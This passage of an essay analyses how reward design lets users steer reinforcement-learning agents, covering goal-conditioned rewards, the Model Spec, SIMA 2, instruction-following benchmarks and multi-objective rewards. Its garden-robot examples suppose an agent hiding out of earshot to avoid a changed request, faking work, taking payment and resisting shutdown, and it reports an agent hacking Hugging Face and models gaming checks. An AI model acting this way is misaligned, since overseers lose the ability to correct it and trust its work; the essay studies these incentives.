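- a bonus b if the door is open when it stops

with later amounts discounted as usual. Every pull of the door lever costs the robot a pebble it could have had. With a discount factor of 0.9, opening the door is worth the trouble only if

b > 1 / (0.9q)

When q is 0.5, a bonus of 2.3 pebbles is enough. When q is 0.05, the bonus has to be more than 22 pebbles, or the robot would learn to leave the door alone. Respecting the reward is sensible if the agent needs options for its own plans, since it is less likely to waste time learning to do useless things in ways that use many pebbles. It is less convenient for a user, because if the robot could open the door either by a slow handle or by breaking the lock, it would learn whichever way uses fewer pebbles.

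### Could a user call on those subtasks?

A user can use such an option only if the agent has already learned it. According to galtay's notes on Sutton's 2025 talk, an OaK agent ranks its features, creates subtasks for the highly ranked ones, and keeps a record of how useful everything is. The options it learns therefore depend on how it judges usefulness. If it judges features by how much they help it collect pebbles, it will rank the door feature low in a world where the door has no effect on pebbles. If it also values features for being new or easy to control, as the comparison with a baby suggests, it may learn to open the door anyway. That would give the user more options but take up capacity the agent could have used to collect pebbles.

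The user also needs a way to say which option they want. The features an agent creates for itself have no English labels. One might respond to the open door, another to a combination of a shadow and a wet patch that happens to be useful on beaches. Someone would have to connect the words "open the door" to the right feature, perhaps by giving examples. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which sets out the wider research programme behind Sutton's work, gives low priority to methods that draw on human input and knowledge, because they typically don't scale with computing power. That may be a reasonable choice for research on learning, but it leaves open how to connect words to options.

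Finally, the request has to override the agent's existing plans. In OaK, the agent chooses an option because it predicts, when planning, that the option will lead to more reward. Hearing "open the door" doesn't change that prediction, so a robot that understood the words could still keep pulling the pebble lever. A developer could add a switch that let the user select any option on the list directly, but longer requests would need a planner that could combine several options to reach a goal other than pebbles. The agent would then be using what it had learned for the user's goal, and the pebble reward would have been only a way to train it.

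No one can yet test how well this would work with a complete OaK agent, because building one is still a long-term goal for Oak Lab.

Sheepdogs suggest the idea is feasible. They stalk and circle sheep using behaviour their ancestors needed for hunting, and a shepherd can trigger parts of it with a whistle. The dogs are born with much of the skill and learn about sheep by working with them. But the whistle means nothing to a young dog until the shepherd has trained it to respond by rewarding obedience.

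## Following instructions as something an agent can be rewarded for

Developers can train an agent much as the shepherd trains the dog, by rewarding it for doing whatever the user asked rather than for collecting pebbles. How well this works depends on what following instructions involves.

### What users need

Silver and Sutton write that people must be able to steer a general-purpose AI "reliably towards arbitrary user-desired behaviours". For the garden robot's owner, that comes to at least five demands:

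- The robot should handle requests that nobody listed in advance, such as propping the gate open with the rake.
- It should act on a request soon, not after it has run out of pebbles to collect.
- It should do so nearly every time, even when the request is rare or inconvenient.
- The owner should be free to change or cancel the request, including when the robot is halfway through.
- The robot should respect limits that the owner didn't mention, such as not trampling the beans on its way to the rake.

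OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is a current attempt to state such demands for real assistants. An October 2026 revision made faithfulness to human intent the spec's foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address.

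Several of the Spec's examples concern unstated limits. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay, rather than invent a death in the family. In another example, a user authorises the model to pay a supplier's regular invoices below $5,000 without asking. The model should still stop if the supplier's bank details change, because that is a common sign of fraud.

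A model can also go wrong by guessing too freely at what people want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but the user decides whether to send it.

Users are free to change their requests, so a later instruction can conflict with an earlier one. Suppose a user asks the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate cake. Under the Spec, the model should check once and then order the cake if the user confirms. thezvi would prefer to let people bind themselves more firmly. Either rule is defensible, but a developer has to choose one before rewarding a model for obedience.

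KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the revised Spec also has a section on human oversight, which states that a model should stay correctable and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

### Putting the request into the observation

Nothing in the mathematics of reinforcement learning stops a single reward from covering every request. Let s be the situation in the garden and g the owner's current request. The developer gives the agent both as its observation and defines the reward as

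r(s, a, g) = 1 if action a completes request g in situation s, and 0 otherwise

The agent maximises its discounted return as before, and the owner can change g at any step. The reward is still one number at each step, and the rule for calculating it never changes. The robot earns a point for bringing the rake when g is "bring the rake" and for watering the beans when g is "water the beans". The best policy for this reward acts differently for different requests, so an agent that learns it is goal-conditioned.

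This removes the apparent contradiction in the steering objection. The pebble robot's reward is a problem because it ignores g, not because it is a single number. Silver and Sutton allow for a single reward that depends on g. They say in a footnote that the reward-is-enough hypothesis may include environments with human interaction and rewards based on human feedback.

Under this formula, a faster response earns more reward without any added term. With γ = 0.9, bringing the rake after five steps is worth 0.59, and bringing it after twenty is worth only 0.12. Richens and colleagues instead build their goals from conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually, and a robot could satisfy an "eventually" goal however long it took to bring the rake.

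Reliability is harder to get because the agent maximises its average reward over all requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is "stop". A robot that ignores "stop" but does everything else perfectly loses only 0.1% of the possible reward, so training does little to teach it to stop. For "stop" to account for a tenth of the total reward, the developer would have to reward it 111 times as much as an ordinary request, or include it far more often in training.

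The reward also has to cover what the owner wants but doesn't say. Suppose the robot can carry the rake to its owner in four steps through the bean bed or in seven steps around it. The short route is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and the long one 0.9⁷, or 0.48. The robot will earn more reward by trampling the beans unless the developer subtracts more than 0.18 for the damage (assuming it happens on the first step). The robot may know that people value their beans, but with this reward that knowledge doesn't affect which route is better.

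A robot might even gain by preventing its owner from changing a request. Suppose it is carrying the rake to its owner, who is three steps away, so delivery is worth 0.73. The owner is about to ask it to water the beans instead, which would take eight steps and is worth 0.43. If the reward follows the last request its microphone recorded, the robot can go behind the shed, out of earshot, and deliver the rake two steps later than it would have for 0.59, which is more than it would get if it heard the new request.

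One fix is to give the robot extra reward equal to what it loses whenever its owner changes the request, here 0.30. Hearing the new request then brings 0.73 in total, so the robot no longer gains by taking the detour. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines this kind of compensation. But the robot now earns the same reward whether or not it hears its owner, so it has no reason to spend even one step repairing a broken microphone. Developers can also change requests at random during training, in ways the agent can't influence. The agent then never learns to avoid these changes, but this doesn't show how it would behave if it could later avoid them.

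### The work hidden in r(s, a, g)

The formula is easy to write because r(s, a, g) can stand for any amount of work. A robot that can put 50 kinds of object in 20 places has 1,000 simple requests to learn, and about a million pairs of requests if the owner can ask for two in a row. Practising each pair once, at one per minute, would take nearly two years. The robot therefore has to generalise to requests it hasn't practised, and maximising reward in training doesn't guarantee that it will.

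Someone or something also has to judge whether the robot has fulfilled each request. A camera can show that the rake has arrived, but it helps less when the owner asks the robot to make the garden nice for their mother's visit, because success depends on what she likes. Developers have used automatic checks, human raters and language models as judges, and some now have a model write a separate reward for each request. The agent learns from the judge's verdicts, so its standard for completing a request can be no better than the judge's.

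Requests that are easy to check are also the easiest to practise in large numbers, so an agent may become very good at putting objects in places and much less good at requests whose success is hard to check, such as pleasing the owner's mother.

### Obedience as a means

A defender of the fixed single reward could reply that none of this is necessary. The pebble collector is supposed to learn language, persuasion and even how to run a company because these skills help it get pebbles. If people give it pebbles for doing what they ask, it should learn to follow instructions too.

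Suppose the robot can earn one pebble per step at the stream, or it can spend six steps fetching the rake, for which the owner will give it p pebbles on the sixth step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, six steps at the stream are worth about 4.7 pebbles, and p pebbles received on the sixth step are worth 0.9⁵p, or about 0.59p. The robot does better by fetching the rake only if p is more than about 7.9.

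| What the owner needs | When the hired robot provides it |
|---|---|
| Handles new requests | If new kinds of job pay often enough to be worth learning |
| Responds promptly | If being late costs it pebbles |
| Does the job reliably | If the pay beats the stream and the owner is likely to notice a bad job |
| Accepts a change of request | If the new job pays as well as the old one |
| Respects unstated limits | If breaking them costs it pebbles |

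The hired robot might handle new requests well. If it understood only "rake", it would miss other work that earns pebbles, so it has a reason to learn a lot of language. That supports Silver and colleagues' argument about skills, but the rest of the table depends on what the owner pays for and can see.

Getting an agent to do jobs reliably can require frequent checks. Suppose each job pays 8 pebbles and takes six steps to do properly, but only one step to fake. Ignoring discounting, an honest job earns 2 pebbles more than spending the same time at the stream. If the owner checks a fraction c of the jobs and refuses to pay for fakes, faking earns 8(1 − c) − 1 more on average. Honest work is therefore better only if the owner checks more than five in every eight jobs (c > 5/8).

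The arrangement also becomes less stable as the robot becomes more capable. If it learns to quarry 100 pebbles per step, the owner has to pay nearly 800 for the rake. The robot might also find where the owner keeps the pebbles and take them without doing the work. A request to shut down permanently is the worst case, because the robot can't collect any payment afterward. Human employees have similar incentives, but laws and concern for their reputation usually constrain them too, and most care about something besides their pay.

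A kinder fixed goal would not solve this, because an agent whose reward was the welfare of humanity would follow an instruction only when it predicted that doing so would help. OpenAI writes in *our approach to the model spec* that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It says the models should follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result, because otherwise OpenAI would have to decide moral questions for everyone when it trained them.

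In a sense, obedience is still a means when a developer rewards it directly, because the agent obeys only to earn reward. But its incentives differ from those of an agent rewarded for something else. If fulfilling requests is the only source of reward, no other source can draw the agent away from them. The agent can still gain by fooling the judge or by influencing what people ask for. Those problems are serious, but the developer can work on them by improving the judge, without having to make obedience more rewarding than everything else the agent could do.

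### Agents that take goals as input

Researchers have been building agents of this kind for more than a decade. In *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015), Schaul, Horgan, Gregor and Silver replaced the value function v(s) with v(s, g), which estimates the return from situation s for goal g. They found that a network could give useful values for new goals that resembled those it had trained on. Silver worked on this basic tool for steerable agents ten years before he and Sutton raised the steering objection.

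DeepMind greatly increased the number of goals in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Its agents trained in XLand, a simulated 3D world, and received goals such as being near a yellow sphere or holding a purple cube, alone or in combination. They earned reward for every step on which their goal was met. The final agents had trained on about 3.4 million tasks. They scored at least some reward on every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that they had not trained on. But scoring some reward is a low standard, and every goal came from a small set of relations between objects and players, so nobody could ask an agent to, for example, make the place look nice.

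SIMA 2, a later DeepMind agent, takes instructions in ordinary language, sees the screen of a 3D video game and acts through a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes how the team trained a small Gemini language model, mainly on recordings of people playing. In some recordings, one person gave live instructions and another carried them out. The team then applied reinforcement learning to tasks that each had a starting point, a written instruction and a function that checks for success. This setup matches the formula r(s, a, g) almost exactly. Some tasks had extra rewards to make the agent better at following instructions and easier to control.

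The team's tests cover several of the owner's demands. In some tasks, the agent gets a new instruction as soon as it completes the previous one, and it succeeds only if it completes them all. Other tasks limit how much the agent can do after it finishes, because an agent that keeps going is hard to direct. In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players, though it was still weak at combat.

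Two games that neither agent had trained on were a harder test. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 completed tasks in only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's. People who had never played these games succeeded on about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks at their first attempt. The SIMA Team warn against comparing these figures too closely with the agent's, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly. ASKA is probably the fairer test, because Gemini had learned from the large amount of writing about Minecraft on the internet.

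SIMA 2 also followed kinds of instructions that were absent from its game training. It followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its game recordings were in English. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it identified the red one. SIMA 1 had learned language only from descriptions of gameplay and could use only the words in them. Most of the improvement on new requests therefore seems to come from Gemini's pretraining on human data.

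With pretraining but no training on gameplay, the same small Gemini model succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks in the training games, and a larger one on 7.0%. Those models could understand a request for the rake, and might know a good deal about rakes, but they could hardly move around in the games. Learning to act also weakened some of the model's other skills. After reinforcement learning, SIMA 2's scores were lower than the original model's, in relative terms, by about 15% on competition mathematics, 20% on graduate-level science questions and 8% on coding.

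The SIMA Team then tried to remove people from the process. One Gemini model set tasks in the game ASKA, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100 using a video of it. Although a model gives this reward, it is grounded because it is based on what happened in the game. SIMA 2 at first reached the passing score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after several rounds of training it passed them all.

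That result is less impressive because the same model supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the agent may have learned partly to satisfy that model. In a separate, more convincing test, people gave instructions in ASKA to an agent trained with the full system, and it built a shelter within an hour. The original SIMA 2 had not got nearly as far.

SIMA 2 shows that an agent can learn to follow a wide range of instructions from a reward that depends on the instruction. It doesn't show that reward alone is enough, since the agent began with a language model and a large collection of human demonstrations. The tasks were mostly short, and SIMA 2 reports that the agent still struggles with long ones and remembers little of what it has done.

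### Does training for reasoning weaken obedience?

Language models offer a different test, because developers often train them with a reward for correct answers alone. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became excellent at mathematics this way but followed fewer than half of the precise instructions in one test. The training may have failed to teach the model to follow instructions, or it may have made the model less obedient than it was before.

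Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built a test called MathIF to study this. They took 420 mathematics problems, from primary school to olympiad level, and added one, two or three instructions that a program could check. A model might have to answer in Chinese, use no commas or finish with a set phrase. They scored each answer in two ways. If I(C_i) is 1 when the answer satisfies instruction C_i and 0 when it doesn't, then for n instructions

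hard accuracy = I(C₁) × I(C₂) × … × I(C_n)

soft accuracy = [ I(C₁) + I(C₂) + … + I(C_n) ] / n

Hard accuracy is closer to what a user means by reliability, because a single failure gives a response a score of zero. The best of 23 open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, had a soft accuracy of 67.1% but a hard accuracy of only 50.7%. Size alone didn't solve the problem, since a model with 70 billion parameters did worse than one with 4 billion.

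Adding instructions also made most models worse at math. Qwen3-14B solved 71.4% of the problems without instructions and 64.3% with them. One small model fell from 52.9% to 31.7%, although asking for an answer without commas doesn't make a problem harder to solve.

Fu and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between reasoning and obedience. Their comparison of different models is weak evidence for this, because the models that were better at mathematics were mostly better at following instructions too. Qwen3-14B was near the top on both, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct was near the bottom. Comparisons of models built from the same base model are more informative, and in these the reasoning models did worse than ordinary assistants on two general tests of instruction-following.

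MathIF includes three small models, each built on the one before. The first learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The second, DeepScaleR, added reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The third, L1, added a reward for keeping to the length the user requested.

| Model | Followed every instruction (of 420 problems) | Mathematics correct without added instructions |
|---|---|---|
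| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 72 | 52.9% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 61 | 58.1% |
| L1-Qwen-1.5B-Exact | 83 | 53.8% |

Rewarding correct answers improved the models' mathematics and may have made them follow instructions less often, although a fall of 11 problems is small enough to be chance. Rewarding them for following one kind of instruction came with a larger gain in instruction following, but most of the improvement in mathematics was lost. Some of that gain is probably limited to the kind of instruction that was rewarded, since MathIF includes instructions about length. Still, the gain suggests that these models ignored instructions mainly because their reward didn't depend on following them.

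The length of the reasoning also seems to matter. Fu and colleagues found that models followed instructions less well as their reasoning grew longer, possibly because the instruction was further from the final answer. Forcing the models to reason briefly helped them follow instructions but made their mathematics less accurate. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) compares the same 15 models with and without step-by-step reasoning, to separate this effect from that of training. Reasoning tended to make the models worse at following instructions. It helped with some details of format and wording, but also led them to overlook simple requirements or add unrequested material. The best remedy in that study was a classifier trained to decide when a model should reason.

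All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable, but obedience is still a problem. OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* presents the incident as an example of how advanced models can break rules or bypass safeguards while pursuing goals people have given them. We can't tell from this incident alone whether training for reasoning caused the agent's failure to respect limits.

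### Rewarding checkable instructions

If models neglect instructions because they aren't rewarded for following them, an obvious remedy is to reward them for it. Pyatkin and colleagues tried this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). They wrote programs to check whether a response followed various instructions, such as using a certain word at least three times, and trained models by reinforcement learning with these checks as the reward. They also built a test, IFBench, from 58 kinds of instruction that were not used in training.

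The training raised one 8-billion-parameter model's score from about 82% to 92% on IF-Eval, an older test whose instructions resembled those in training. On IFBench, whose instructions were new to the model, its score rose from about 29% to 46%. The IFBench result matters more for steering, because users constantly ask for things that training didn't cover. Rewarding some instructions clearly helped the model follow others, but it still failed more than half the time on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on a wider variety of instructions, and on several at once, improved the results on unfamiliar ones.

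The remedy also brought back the problem of judging whether an instruction has been fulfilled. A program can check whether an explanation contains commas, but not whether it explains the subject. After training, some models followed the checkable instruction at the expense of the task, producing worse answers that passed the check. Pyatkin and colleagues reduced this by adding a score from a preference reward model, so that an answer had to satisfy the program and probably appeal to people too.

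## Combining several signals into one reward

Pyatkin and colleagues got better answers by adding a score from a preference model to their automatic checks. Most assistants need some combination of this kind, because users usually care about several things at once. The simplest way to get one reward from several signals is a weighted sum:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a signal, such as pebbles collected or plants watered, and each w is its weight. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that a weighted sum turns the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward. How much the sum leaves out depends on what the user wants.

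### When a reward can express a goal

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* works out when this is true. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything that happens to an agent over some period, and between gambles on histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

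- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor γ, which may depend on the step.

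If preferences meet every condition except temporal γ-indifference, each history h still has a utility u(h), and the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. A reward can then pay for each step t by how much it raises the utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Temporal γ-indifference removes this dependence.

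Some reasonable goals break the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can't represent values that a person considers impossible to compare, as justice and mercy might be for some people. A limit on an average can break independence. Suppose the garden robot's owner wants as many pebbles as possible, provided the robot tramples no more than one bean plant a day on average. If the robot takes a careful route, it brings three pebbles and tramples nothing. If it takes a fast route, it brings 10 and tramples two plants. The owner prefers the careful route because the fast one breaks the limit.

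Now suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning and stays in the shed if it lands tails. On average, the careful route then brings 1.5 pebbles a day, while the fast one brings 5 and tramples one plant. That is within the limit, so the owner now prefers the fast route. No penalty per trampled plant can reproduce this change of preference, because the careful route is better whenever the penalty is above 3.5 pebbles and the fast route is better whenever it is lower, with or without the coin.

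### A task that needs memory

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no reward depending only on the current state and action can express certain tasks. In one example, an agent has two states and two actions, and must take a different action in each state.

In the garden, the robot might pass a front gate and then a back gate every evening. The owner wants it to lock exactly one of them but doesn't mind which. Let y be the extra reward for locking the back gate instead of leaving it open. Locking only the front gate has to earn more than locking both, so y must be negative. But locking only the back gate has to earn more than locking neither, so y must be positive.

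The robot needs to remember what it did at the front gate. If its state includes this, the owner can give it one point for doing the opposite at the back gate. Abel and colleagues excluded rewards that depend on history, partly because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length, but here the robot only has to remember one fact.

Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small artificial worlds and found that, in nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. Each task was a set of policies that the reward had to make equally good and better than all others. They also showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two worlds but no single reward that works in both, which matters to a designer who doesn't know which world the agent will end up in.

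### Wood and water

*Scalar reward is not enough* argues that intelligent agents constantly face conflicting aims. A self-driving car, for example, has to weigh travel time against energy use and possible harm to people, animals and property. The weighted combinations that Silver and colleagues allow can balance such aims, but some good compromises are not the best choice under any weights.

Suppose the owner takes the robot to a cabin with no firewood or running water. Each day the robot can gather wood in the forest, fetch water from the well, or do both and lose some of the day to walking between them. Let w be the reward's weight on wood and 1 − w its weight on water.

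| Day's plan | Loads of wood | Loads of water | Weighted score | Smaller of the two amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
| Well | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
| Divided day | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The forest plan scores 5 or more if w is at least one half, and the well plan scores more than 5 if w is smaller. The divided day always scores 4, so no weighting selects it. An owner who needs some heat and some water every day would still prefer it to a day that lacks one of them.

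A weighted sum never selects the divided day because the point (4, 4) lies below the straight line between (10, 0) and (0, 10). If the robot could bring 6 loads of each, a weighted sum would select the divided day for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. *gTLO* (2022) cites such missed compromises as a reason to study other ways of combining objectives.

A strict priority is harder still to express. Suppose the owner would not accept any added risk of a forest fire for any amount of wood. If the robot can bring at most 10 loads a day, worth one point each, a penalty of 11 points makes any day with a fire worse than any day without one. But a one-in-a-million chance of starting a fire lowers a route's expected reward by only 0.000011 points, so the robot will take that route for one extra load. A larger penalty only reduces the risk the robot will accept. This kind of priority breaks the continuity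 condition. I don't expect many owners to hold it consistently, because the robot could never leave the cabin if every trip carried some tiny risk.

### Averages and single days

One reply to the cabin example is that the robot could alternate days between the forest and the well. It would then average 5 loads of wood and 5 of water per day, more of both than if it divided each day between them. The owner should prefer this if the cabin has a woodshed and a water tank, but would be either cold or thirsty every day if neither wood nor water could be stored overnight.

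The difference is in when the owner's preferences apply. Let G be the amounts of wood and water from one day, and let u(G) be the smaller amount. For alternating days,

u(E[G]) = min(5, 5) = 5

E[u(G)] = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0

The first line averages the days and then computes the value, while the second computes the value of each day and then averages. Both give 4 for the divided day. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a patient choosing a treatment, who cares about their own outcome rather than the average over all patients. The two calculations always agree for a weighted sum, so the distinction is easy to miss.

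Sometimes more than one timescale matters. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) simulated a company that assigns three workers to three jobs involving a toxic substance. Harm rises steeply at about 25 units in a day or 400 in a month. When only daily doses counted, the agent tended to leave workers in the jobs that matched their skills. The most skilled worker then receives about 17.5 units a day, which is below the daily level but adds up to 525 in 30 days, above the monthly level.

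Trained on the harm from each month's total, the agent rotated the workers and kept everyone near 400, though they sometimes exceeded the daily level. Trained on long-run average doses, it protected two workers at the expense of the least experienced one. Combining all three measures made this imbalance worse. Each measure added up the safety of the three workers, so the agent could offset harm to one by protecting the other two. The experiment was a small illustration with three runs per method, but it shows that a formula can be wrong about how to treat harm to different people, as well as about timescales.

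### A reward that keeps count

The cabin's owner can use a scalar reward to get the robot to divide its day between wood and water. The robot earns one point whenever the smaller of the day's two totals goes up. If it has brought three loads of wood and two of water, another load of water earns a point and another load of wood earns nothing. Without discounting, the divided day earns 4 points. A day spent entirely in the forest or entirely at the well earns none, so alternating between those two kinds of day also earns nothing.

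This is an example of rewarding each increase in utility. The robot has to track the day's totals, but that takes little memory. With 0 to 10 loads of each, there are at most 121 combinations, far fewer than the possible histories of the day.

The cabin example is therefore a good objection to fixed weights, but not to scalar rewards in general. Goals about averages over many days, such as the limit on trampled plants, are a more serious problem for a reward that the agent adds up step by step. Even then, methods with several rewards typically use a utility function to turn the results into one number that ranks all the policies, as *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes.

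*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* accepts that several rewards can express preferences that a single reward can't, but those preferences break at least one of the paper's conditions. Using several rewards is therefore an advantage only if the user really has such preferences. Someone who hasn't decided how to weigh wood against water may benefit more from help deciding than from a new kind of reward.

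Keeping the signals separate has other advantages. *Scalar reward is not enough* argues that maximising one signal without limit is dangerous, and proposes a practical routine in which an agent learns policies for many possible trade-offs, uses one, and lets people review the result and switch to another. A reviewer can tell what went wrong from "10 wood, 0 water" but not from a score of 5. Separate signals also let an agent adapt quickly when its owner's priorities change, as with the two levers.

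### Storing what each policy brings

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, made use of this advantage. Silver was one of the paper's authors. For each policy π, the agent stores the amount of each signal that it expects to collect, with later amounts discounted as usual:

ψ^π(s, a) = E_π[φ_{t+1} + γφ_{t+2} + γ²φ_{t+3} + … | S_t = s, A_t = a]

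These expected totals are the policy's successor features. If the reward is a weighted sum of the signals, the policy's expected return is the dot product

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

The agent multiplies each expected total by its weight and adds the results. It can learn these totals by temporal-difference learning, treating each signal as if it were a reward.

Suppose the garden robot has learned a pebble round, which brings 8 pebbles and waters 1 plant, and a watering round, which brings 2 pebbles and waters 7 plants. When the owner cares mostly about pebbles, with weights of (0.8, 0.2), the pebble round scores 6.6 and the watering round 3.0. In a drought, the owner changes the weights to (0.2, 0.8):

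(8, 1) · (0.2, 0.8) = 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4

(2, 7) · (0.2, 0.8) = 0.4 + 5.6 = 6.0

The robot switches to the watering round immediately, without further training. The threshold for switching is at equal weights, where both rounds score 4.5.

The robot can also combine its rounds. At each step, it can score every action under every stored policy and take the highest-scoring one. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. They proved that if the stored totals are accurate, the resulting behaviour is at least as good as the best stored policy. It can be better, for instance if the robot starts on the pebble round and switches to watering when it passes the tap.

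They also proved a limit on how much reward the agent can lose compared with the best possible policy. If w is the new set of weights, w_j are the weights for which the agent has already learned optimal policies, and its predictions are exact, the loss is at most

(2 / (1 − γ)) × φ_max × min_j ‖w − w_j‖

where φ_max is the greatest length of the vector of signals. With γ = 0.9 and vectors of length at most 1, new weights at a distance of 0.1 from familiar ones can cost at most 2, out of a highest possible return of 10. At a distance of 0.5, the limit is 10, so it guarantees nothing useful.

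In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms collecting objects whose values changed every 20,000 steps. Across 250 such changes, successor features gave more than twice the average return of another method that reused old policies. In another experiment, a simulated arm trained on 4 of 12 targets also got better at reaching the other 8.

### Where this fails

The method assumes that only the reward changes, so if someone builds a fence across the garden, the stored totals are wrong even if the weights are right. The signals also help only with requests that someone anticipated, as with the lever robot's extra rewards. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), gives some guarantees for rewards that the signals can't express exactly, but these help little if the missing signal is the one the owner cares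 about.

In principle, a developer could avoid missing signals by having one for every possible state of the world. Mertens and colleagues point out that any reward for being in a particular state is then a weighted sum of these signals. But even a garden with 300 places where the robot could stand and 50 plants that could each be wet or dry would need 300 × 2⁵⁰ signals, about 3.4 × 10¹⁷.

Successor features have the same problem as weighted sums. Storing (4, 4) for the divided day at the cabin doesn't help, because the dot product is always highest for either the forest or the well. A signal for the smaller of the two amounts delivered at each step doesn't help either, because the robot brings one load at a time, so the smaller amount is always zero. The developer could add the day's running totals to the state and use increases in the smaller total as a signal, but would have to think of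 this before training.

Finally, the agent may not have stored the right policies. The number of policies needed to cover every possible weighting often grows exponentially with the number of signals. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reduced this number in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* by training a second policy that changes the weights as the situation changes. They proved that the method can produce an optimal policy for every weighting while storing no more policies than the older approach. In a simulated mining task with three signals, the method came close to the best possible results with two or three stored policies.

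Changing the weights during the task also makes some non-linear goals possible. In one test, the agent had to collect every item of one type before touching the other type. The new method succeeded where an ordinary agent learning from scratch failed. At the cabin, a robot that knew the day's totals could use the forest weights until it had four loads of wood, then switch to the well weights. But the second policy needs training for each new non-linear goal, so the agent can't switch to one immediately.

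### Combining tasks with logic

Weights suit requests for more of one thing and less of another, but many other requests use words like "and", "or" and "not". Abel and colleagues mention work by Tasse and colleagues on combining learned tasks with these words. The basic idea is to store a value for each possible outcome under each task, then take the smaller value for "and" and the larger one for "or".

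Suppose the robot has learned to bring tools and to bring blue things, and the owner asks for a blue tool. A nearby red rake has a value of 10 as a tool and 0 as a blue thing. A nearby blue bucket has a value of 0 as a tool and 10 as a blue thing. A blue trowel at the far end of the garden has a value of 4 for both. Scoring each object by the smaller of its two values selects the trowel, although no weighted sum would.

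Requests that involve order also need memory. Abel and colleagues also point to temporal logic, which can state rules such as "water the beans before fetching the rake", and to reward machines, which track the stage a task has reached and can change the reward at each stage. A reward machine with a separate stage for "front gate locked" would solve the two-gate problem. These methods make it easier to state complicated goals exactly, but someone still has to translate the owner's words into the right symbols.

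### Taking a new reward without retraining

Recent agents learn their own signals instead of using a developer's list. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes a behavioural foundation model as an agent that trains without rewards in one fixed world and can then immediately produce a good policy for many rewards.

A common method is the forward-backward representation. The agent learns a list of numbers B(s′) for each situation s′, and another list F(s, a, z) whose dot product with B(s′) predicts how much time policy z will spend in s′ later on. To set a new task, a user or a program gives rewards r(s_i) to a sample of N recorded situations, and the agent computes

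z = (1/N) Σ_i r(s_i) B(s_i)

The agent then follows the policy for that z. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that such policies did about 80% as well on simulated control tasks as agents trained specifically for each task. These policies depend on what the agent explored beforehand, and *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this dependence among the open problems.

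In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a real humanoid robot with 29 joints. They trained one policy in simulation, using recordings of human movement to keep its behaviour natural. The robot could then copy a motion, reach a pose or pursue a new reward without retraining. When they added together a reward for moving backwards and a reward for raising the arms, the robot did both.

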